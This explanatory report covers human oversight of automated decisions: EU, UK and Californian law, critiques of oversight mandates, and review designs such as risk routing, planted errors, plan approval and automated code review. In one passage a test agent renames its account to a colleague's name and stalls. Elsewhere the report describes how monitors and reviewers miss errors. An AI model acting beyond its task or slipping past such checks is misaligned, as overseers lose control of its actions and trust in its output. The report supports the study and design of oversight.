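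Article 14 mainly places a duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 is most specific about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. For a benefits decision, the article does not specify a number of reviewers or a minimum review time.

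Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the benefits office. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the office must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

An experienced caseworker with permission to reverse any refusal could meet the first three conditions and still have only 90 seconds. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the provision doesn't say so, and it leaves the office free to organize its own resources. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. The chart identifies the reviewer but can't show whether she has opened any files.

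### When the AI Act's duties begin

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

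Systems already in use get more time. If the benefits office launches its software before December 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, because it is a public authority. A private lender that launches a credit-scoring system before then has no deadline unless the system's design changes significantly. The approaching rule could therefore encourage lenders to deploy sooner and discourage them from making significant improvements later.

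The omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so organizations must still choose competent overseers under Article 26. But it weakened a separate, more general duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a specific level. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle whether a reviewer is entitled to enough time.

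The Commission can limit Article 14 for some products where other EU law already gives equal or better protection. A hospital's diagnostic software might therefore fall under a different oversight rule from the benefits office's system.

### Decisions that software takes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and already covers the benefits office. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

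The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. If so, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either of them under the rules on automated decisions, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

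The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. So having a bank employee formally refuse the loan doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office if its reviewer confirms almost everything. But SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender, and the court didn't decide whether the same rule applies when the software and the reviewer belong to one organization.

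Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025, in a separate omnibus on data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. Negotiations on the final law can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until a new law passes, the existing Article 22 applies.

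### The British test and a Californian rule for doctors

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Recording a reviewer's name is therefore not enough to meet the test, but the Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or what share of errors it must catch.

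The same Act allows fully automated decisions more widely, as long as they don't rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organization has to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. This gives a British lender less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, because it can automate openly and spend the money on handling complaints. The stricter rules will often still apply to a benefits office that uses medical information.

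California goes further for health insurance. SB 1120, a state law in effect since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signed refusals without opening a file, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would violate SB 1120. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes. This comes closer to requiring a result, but it doesn't apply to the doctor who checks the tool.

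| Rule | What it demands | Would 90 seconds per draft be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people are able to oversee | Yes, since the duty concerns the system's design |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, with training, authority and support | Unclear, because "support" may not include time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Presence, with a real influence on the decision | Probably not, if the office almost always follows the software |
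| UK data protection law | Presence that amounts to meaningful involvement | Probably not |
| California's SB 1120 | A competent clinician who considers the patient's records | Only if a clinician could consider them in that time |

None of these rules requires the reviewer to catch a particular share of errors, so an organization could comply with all of them without measuring what share she catches.

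### Green's case against oversight mandates

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some rely on human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. None of the strictest policies defines "meaningful", although they all exclude rubber-stamping.

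Under these policies, reviewers are usually expected to be free to override the software, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green argues that the evidence is against all three expectations. American judges can already override risk scores, and they often do so to detain defendants whom the software recommended for release. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

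Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard is worse than a missing one, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It still allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have stopped judges from using them until they improved.

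A councillor who learned that the benefits office's software was wrongly refusing 12 people a day might demand that the office fix or withdraw it. Once the office has hired its reviewer, it can answer that an experienced caseworker confirms every refusal. The councillor may well accept this answer, even though the caseworker catches few of the errors.

Later experiments with recruiters, physicians and software testers mostly support the first part of Green's argument. But it doesn't apply to every reviewer. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool for screening families.

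The evidence that mandates legitimize bad systems is weaker. *Loomis* is a good example, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the software. But Green doesn't compare places with and without mandates, so he can't show how many agencies would have rejected a system if there had been no oversight rule to reassure them. Some would surely have deployed it anyway, without human review.

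Green wants to keep human judgment but stop relying on it to fix bad software. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The benefits office would have to test its reviewer on files with known errors, measure how many errors she catches at 90 seconds per file, and publish the result before sending the first letter to an applicant.

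That would considerably delay good systems along with bad ones, and the office's caseworkers would continue to make their own mistakes in the meantime. A fair test would have to compare the software and reviewer against the caseworkers they replace. Green's proposal partly allows for this, since it also calls for evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human reviewer to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame even if they had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

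One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators. But a control panel light had misled the operators about a valve that was stuck open. The light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close the valve.

Green cites Elish's work and describes a more recent example, in which Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software also blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

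Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. They had some control, so blaming them wasn't entirely wrong. But the blame was incomplete because it fell only on the people who had used the match, not on those who had bought the system.

The benefits reviewer has less control than the detective. She can reverse any refusal, but she can't read 240 files in six hours, change the software or hire a colleague. If a wrongly refused tenant loses her home, the file will show the reviewer's name next to the decision. The office will probably have to answer for the decision in court, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. But the office can still discipline the reviewer, and it is easier to announce that she was careless than that managers gave her an impossible job.

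### What mandates provide even when review is weak

Oversight mandates can be useful even if the reviewer misses most errors, because they can give applicants a way to contest a decision, create a record, and force the organization to put some resources into review.

Reviewing contested decisions makes good use of scarce time. Suppose 20 of the 240 refused applicants object each day, including four of the 12 who were wrongly refused. Their files would take four hours to review properly and would contain four errors, while 20 files picked at random would contain one on average. But the other eight wrongly refused applicants never object, and those who do object have already been refused. An objection is therefore a remedy rather than a human checkpoint, unless the office gives applicants time to object before a refusal takes effect.

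Adding a human reviewer can weaken this protection. Under the GDPR, people can demand human intervention and contest the outcome when a decision is solely automated under a contract or by consent. Where a national law authorizes the automation, as it might for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards. But if the new reviewer counts as real human involvement, Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply. Applicants may still have an ordinary right of appeal against a benefits decision, but the reviewer has weakened their position under data protection law while catching few errors, which supports Green's argument. The *SCHUFA* ruling and the British test reduce this risk by basing the classification on what the person contributes to the decision.

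Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when AI makes or assists in decisions about them. This duty applies whether or not a person reviews the output, so an applicant would at least learn that there was an automated recommendation they could question.

The case for keeping a record is stronger, but the law requires only a limited one. Deployers must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs may show what the software recommended but not which documents the reviewer opened. An applicant who gets legal advice after seven months may also find that the log has been deleted.

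A detailed log would help to address Elish's concern. If it showed that the reviewer had confirmed 240 refusals in six hours, a tribunal could see that the office had given her too little time. A log with only her name and the word "confirmed" would be evidence against her. Managers therefore influence who gets blamed when they decide what to log.

The argument about budgets depends most on how the law is worded. A rule that requires only a person's presence costs the office one salary, which is low enough for the deployment to go ahead, but one reviewer has time to read only one refusal in eight. If regulators read "support" in Article 26 to include 12 minutes per draft, the office would need eight reviewers. At that price, the office might improve the software until fewer cases needed review, or decide that the system wasn't worth having.

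## Ways of organising review when volume exceeds reviewers' time

A benefits office that needs eight reviewers but can pay for only one has to decide how she spends her six hours. She can give every draft 90 seconds, or read some properly and leave the rest. The office could also have her check the software's plan before it starts work, use other software to check the drafts, or let fewer cases into the system.

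| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What the check covers | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by risk | Every output, with a risk score | A person on risky outputs, with a lighter check or none on the rest | The riskiest outputs, in depth | Serious errors get low scores |
| Random samples with planted errors | A random share of outputs, plus some known errors | A person, for the sampled outputs only | The outputs and the reviewers themselves | Most real errors lie outside the sample |
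| Approval of plans | The steps an AI agent proposes | The person who set the task | The intention, before work starts | The error enters later |
| Automated review | Every output | Software alone, or a person after it | Whatever the software can recognize | The checker shares the author's blind spots |
| Limits on volume | Only as many outputs as reviewers can handle | A person | Everything that gets in | Good cases wait or stay out |

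### Spending 100 hours evenly or by risk

Reviewers with too much to check often start by trying to check everything. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

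An example with invented rates shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers have 100 hours a week to review 2,000 AI drafts, of which 80 are wrong. They catch half of the errors in drafts they review for ten minutes and a fifth of the errors in drafts they review for three minutes. Software can sort the drafts into 400 high-risk ones, of which 16% are wrong, and 1,600 low-risk ones, of which 1% are wrong.

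| | Drafts | Errors among them | Minutes per draft | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenly:** all drafts | 2,000 | 80 | 3 | 100 | 16 |
| **By risk:** high-risk drafts | 400 | 64 | 10 | 67 | 32 |
| **By risk:** random sample of low-risk drafts | 200 | 2 | 10 | 33 | 1 |
| **By risk:** other low-risk drafts | 1,400 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same 100 hours, the handlers catch 33 errors instead of 16.

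The gain depends entirely on how well the score predicts errors. If it did not predict them at all, the errors would be spread evenly, with 16 among the "high-risk" drafts and 8 in the sample. The handlers would then catch 12, fewer than if they had looked briefly at everything, because reviewers catch the most errors per minute at the start of a review.

Routing by risk also sends out 1,400 drafts that nobody has read. An insurer can't do this where a law requires a person in every decision, but it can still vary how thoroughly people check each draft. A Swedish breast-screening programme used AI in this way.

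### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about one woman in 200. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether software could identify the mammograms that needed a second reading. Half the women had the usual two readers, and the other half had AI-supported screening.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, and they could take a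 difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

An interim analysis, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, shows how well the score concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Lång and colleagues assume a reading speed of 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, a second reading of the lowest-scoring group would have taken about 600 hours and probably found very few more cancers.

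*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of readings and the number of cancers found at screening in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

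| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and the share of healthy women whom they correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

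The interval cancer rate is the most important result for oversight, because interval cancers include those that a lighter check would miss. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to test, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

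The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The extra detections include more invasive cancers, so they are probably not all harmless.

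The 44% also refers to readings, not to radiologists' total work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norway's screening programme, found that reading screening images took up 9% of its radiologists' available working days in 2024. Cutting that by 44% would free about 4% of their time, which is still useful in a country short of radiologists.

### Why routing worked in breast screening

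The screening programme controls the volume of images by inviting women every 18 months to two years, or annually in some cases, so faster reading doesn't bring in more images. A company whose AI writes software has no such limit, and any reviewer time it saves may go into reading more code.

The readers were also well trained. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists still did the whole job themselves, unlike a claims handler who only approves drafts.

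Perhaps most importantly, the researchers could find out who had cancer, using tissue results for the women whom radiologists called back and a cancer registry for the others. They had also agreed to consider stopping the trial if detection fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the point at which they would have counted the AI-supported reading as unsafe. An insurer has no comparable record of wrongful refusals, because many customers who are wrongly refused never complain.

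The trial didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also combined the routing with the marks on suspicious areas. The routing accounts for most of the saved readings, but the marks may account for much of the extra detection.

Lång and colleagues deliberately tried to use automation bias. They showed radiologists the risk score, expecting this to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. This seems to have worked during the trial, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Every image was still read by at least one radiologist, so the result is not evidence for leaving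 low-risk cases unread.

### How much review a reliability target requires

The Swedish researchers could use earlier studies of the same software to choose the score that triggered a second reading. An organization with a new AI agent has to work out its own threshold. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do so before deployment. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations.

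In the READY method, the organization first runs the agent on cases with known answers and records its reported confidence in each. It uses half of the cases to look for the confidence threshold that sends the fewest cases to a person while beating a reliability target by at least five percentage points. It then tests that threshold on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

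The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c × s + (1 − c) × h

Here *c* is the share of cases that go through without review, *s* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Meeting a 76% target required people to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 audits would need about 65 hours of review with GPT-5.4 and 49 with Sonnet 5.

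The difference arises because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Across all 16 systems, this ability was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, so no threshold would work except one that sent every case to review. An organization that chooses the most accurate model could therefore end up with more review work than necessary.

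A review percentage at a single target is a rough measure, though, because a system can often only meet the target by overshooting it. Sonnet 5 reached an estimated 85.6%:

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

The last number in that sum is the weakest, because nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, so no system could exceed 90% even if people reviewed everything. To reach a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. Real reviewers may get fewer than 90% right, because they would see the cases the agent was least sure about, which may be harder for people too, and because they may follow the agent's wrong answer.

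READY makes it possible to calculate how accurate the reviewers have to be. Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewers who got only 68% of cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who got 81% right. An organization could measure its reviewers' actual accuracy before choosing between the two. It should also ask whether 76% is good enough, since that leaves almost a quarter of audits wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in a first pass through old records but not in a decision about treatment.

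### Random samples and planted errors

If a score ranks certain errors as low-risk, reviewers who check only high-risk cases will never see them. Checking a random sample of the other cases can reveal these errors. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have an AI model rate its confidence in each output. Experts then review the outputs with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings.

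In the 100-hour example, the handlers read 200 of the 1,600 low-risk drafts. Suppose a faulty weather lookup has produced 40 wrong payments, all of them among the low-risk drafts. About five will be in the sample, and the handlers will catch two or three, which hardly reduces the week's losses. But each wrong payment has a one in 16 chance of being sampled and caught, so the handlers have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the insurer keeps a good log, it can use that one to find the others.

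A sample is much less useful against an error that happens once. If the assistant misreads a single receipt, the chance that anyone notices is only one in 16. Sampling therefore suits errors that repeat and that the organization can reverse, such as small overpayments, but it would be a poor safeguard against mistaken refusals of urgent treatment.

The sample also doesn't show how many errors the handlers overlooked. To estimate that, the insurer needs to plant drafts with known errors in the queue. If it plants 50 and the handlers catch 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. Even this rough estimate takes more than eight of the 100 hours, and somebody has to remove the planted drafts before they reach customers.

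Planting errors may help reviewers as well as test them, because people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. The experiments with software testers and teaching experts used planted errors only to measure reviewers, so they don't show whether planting errors keeps people alert over months.

Handlers may learn to recognize the planted drafts, perhaps because they all have the same invented broker. A manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate has a reason to plant drafts with easy mistakes. It would be better for someone outside the claims department to plant them, and that person could copy mistakes from past complaints.

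### Approving plans and keeping runs short

When an AI agent asks for approval before every step, its user soon approves everything. An organization can instead limit how far the agent goes before a person steps in, or have a person approve the whole plan at the start.

Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 fixed the main sequence of steps in advance. Some also restricted what the agent could change. For instance, one agent that investigates software failures has read-only access and writes a report for an engineer, who decides what to do.

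These limits are deliberate. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams give up some of the agent's capability in return for control. The limits probably helped agents get into production, because a team that couldn't prove its agent was reliable could at least limit the damage. Agents have become considerably more capable since then, so the typical limit may now be higher.

Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate agents, used by 74% of respondents, though only 31 people answered that question. The figure includes checks during development, so it isn't the share of systems that had a human checkpoint in production. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught.

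Approving each step of a task might take 40 decisions. Approving a plan takes one, and the reviewer has more information to base it on. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But a reviewer who approves a plan can catch only the errors already in it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where the errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error began in how the task was set up in 13 runs, in a decision about what to do in 24, while an agent was carrying out a step in 34, and later in the other 24, for example when an agent misread a result. A check of the plan could have caught at most the first two groups, or 37 of the 95 errors (39%), and probably fewer, since agents also make decisions in the middle of a run.

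Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The plan was fine, but the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A manager who had approved the plan would have had no reason to expect this.

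The percentages are approximate. Claude, an AI model, read the runs and judged where each error began. In 37 of 88 runs, it chose an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive. Both can be right, because Claude was looking for the origin of the error and the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how many other failures a check of the plan would prevent.

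For an insurer, approving a plan makes most sense when the steps are predictable and a wrong plan would waste a lot of work. The insurer still needs a final check before any money leaves the company.

### Automated review before or instead of a person

In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A separate AI model that checked the record for contradictions might have caught many of these errors, although Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

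Automated review can either filter outputs before a person sees them or replace the person. Medicine provides some good evidence for replacement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (confidence interval from no difference to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (from 7% fewer to 4% more). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

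Automated review has spread widely in software, but the evidence on quality is weaker. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. They compared three periods: before AI reviewers, when projects used language models that commented on the code, and when they used agents that could also look up the rest of the project and run tools.

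| How projects took up AI review | Share of projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines, before AI | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Heavily from the start, with language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Quickly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Decisions became faster in two of the three groups. Some of the speedup may come from measuring time in days per 1,000 lines, because reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes. A 100-line change that waits two days counts as 20 days per 1,000 lines, while a 400-line change with the same wait counts as five. Other things may also have changed in these projects over the same years.

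Quality did not improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as a decision that takes more than two days or a change of more than 500 lines. In the periods with AI, at least one of these signs appeared in 69 to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 78 to 94% of those with AI reviewers.

Most of the difference comes from a single sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request will always meet that condition. The study didn't count defects, so it gives no direct evidence that the code got worse or better.

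It does show how automated review can change what people do. In the faster kinds of review, an agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The record shows a human review, but the reviewer hadn't seen the bug the change was supposed to fix.

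Pull requests are merged less often when only agents review them. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests on which only review agents had commented, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had commented. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents review badly. People may not comment on a change because nobody wants it, and a strict reviewer would also lower the merge rate.

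Chowdhury and colleagues think noise is part of the reason. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that developers abandoned after agent-only review, less than about a third of the comments concerned a significant problem. The researchers identified such comments partly by keywords and didn't examine merged pull requests in the same way, so they can't show that noise caused the abandonment. But noise wastes reviewers' time even if it doesn't lead to abandonment. The researchers cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. If an insurer's automated checker raises 100 alarms a day and 90 are false, the insurer's handlers will spend most of their time checking good drafts, and they may start to ignore the alarms.

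The opposite danger is trusting automated checks too much. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These developers knew their oversight was imperfect and were aiming for efficiency. Relying on tests is reasonable if they cover what matters, but an agent that misunderstood the task may have written tests with the same misunderstanding.

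### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

A second check adds much only if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and two automated checkers each catch 80% of errors. The first misses ten. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches eight of those ten, and two errors get through. If both checkers run on the same model with the same instructions, the second may miss the same ten, and the insurer would be paying for a check that catches nothing new.

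Such errors, which statisticians call correlated, are likely when the checker has the same training as the author or works from the same information. If an assistant misreads "accidental damage" in a policy because the phrase usually has a broader meaning in other policies, a second copy of the model will probably misread it too. Chowdhury and colleagues note that code-review agents often check code written by the same provider's models, but they don't measure how often the agents and models make the same errors.

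People and software can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the testers caught six of the 116 that the classifier had let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Breast screening suggests a similar overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in the Swedish trial on past Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one due. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second at 44.5%. Many interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier image, so a blind spot shared by the software and radiologists may explain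 only part of this result. Still, if a programme assigned a second reader only to top-scoring images, more than half of interval cancers would get only one reader.

An organization can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different information. A model given the policy, the receipt and the weather record has a better chance of catching a mistake than one given only the assistant's summary. A model from another company may also help, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. The checker could also do a different task, such as calculating the payment from scratch and comparing the result with the assistant's.

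Naito's more basic objection is that an unreliable checker itself needs checking, so a person who relies on it is approving something nobody has reviewed. The premise is right, but it applies to human reviewers too. An organization can plant errors to measure how often any checker, human or model, fails, without anyone having to repeat all its work. It can also measure how much human and model failures overlap by giving both the same planted errors and counting the ones that neither catches.

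### Limiting what comes in

All these designs try to get more out of reviewers' time, but an organisation can instead limit the AI's output to what reviewers have time to check. An insurer whose ten handlers can properly review 360 drafts a day could cap its assistant at that number and handle other claims as it did before. A software company could limit how many AI-written changes each developer may have waiting for review.

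A limit of this kind makes a shortage of reviewers visible, so managers have to hire more reviewers, improve the drafts or accept a smaller deployment. However, the AI system produces less than it could, and an executive who looks only at output might regard the deployment as stalled.

Limits are harder to design where anyone can submit. Naito describes two limits set by arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication. In 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

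A limit on the number of submissions encourages people to put more into each one. A patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages, but each counts as one submission. Naito therefore proposes a score based on features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. The office would limit the total score it admits in each period, so nobody would have to judge the content before admitting a submission. Submitters who wanted to exceed the limit would have to wait, and the waiting time would be tied to their identity.

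This could turn away good work along with bad. An honest inventor with a complicated machine gets a high score, and a wealthy company can find ways around a waiting time. Countable features may also be a poor measure of difficulty, since a short application can be very hard to assess. Naito acknowledges many of these drawbacks, including delays and unequal burdens. Nobody has yet tested whether the score matches the time reviewers need.

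Naito estimates the benefit with a simulation based on assumed growth rates. In the median run, the load exceeds reviewers' capacity three years later with the limit than with only hiring and training more reviewers. In most runs, that advantage disappears if the limit stops working within about six years, for instance because people learn to get around it. Naito presents the design as a temporary measure to give institutions time to adapt.

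## Whether slow adoption gives institutions time to build oversight

Slow adoption of AI might give institutions time to adapt, much like Naito's limits on submissions, though nobody plans it. An insurer that needs two years to connect its claims assistant and get legal approval can use that time to train reviewers and watch what happens to the insurers that went first.

### The argument for slow adoption

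Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a widely read version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, a firm or person's decision to adopt them, and the technology's diffusion through society. Each step can only happen so fast, so a better model can appear suddenly but take decades to change an industry. They also think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. If so, most of the risk arrives no faster than organizations can change.

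Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating criminal risk. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital that tries such a tool on one ward can discover these problems with much less harm than one that installs it everywhere.

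Failures can also lead to new rules. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Afterwards, American markets introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Audits and insurance could develop similarly, because an auditor needs examples of failures to know what to test, and an insurer can hardly price cover for AI errors before anyone has made a claim.

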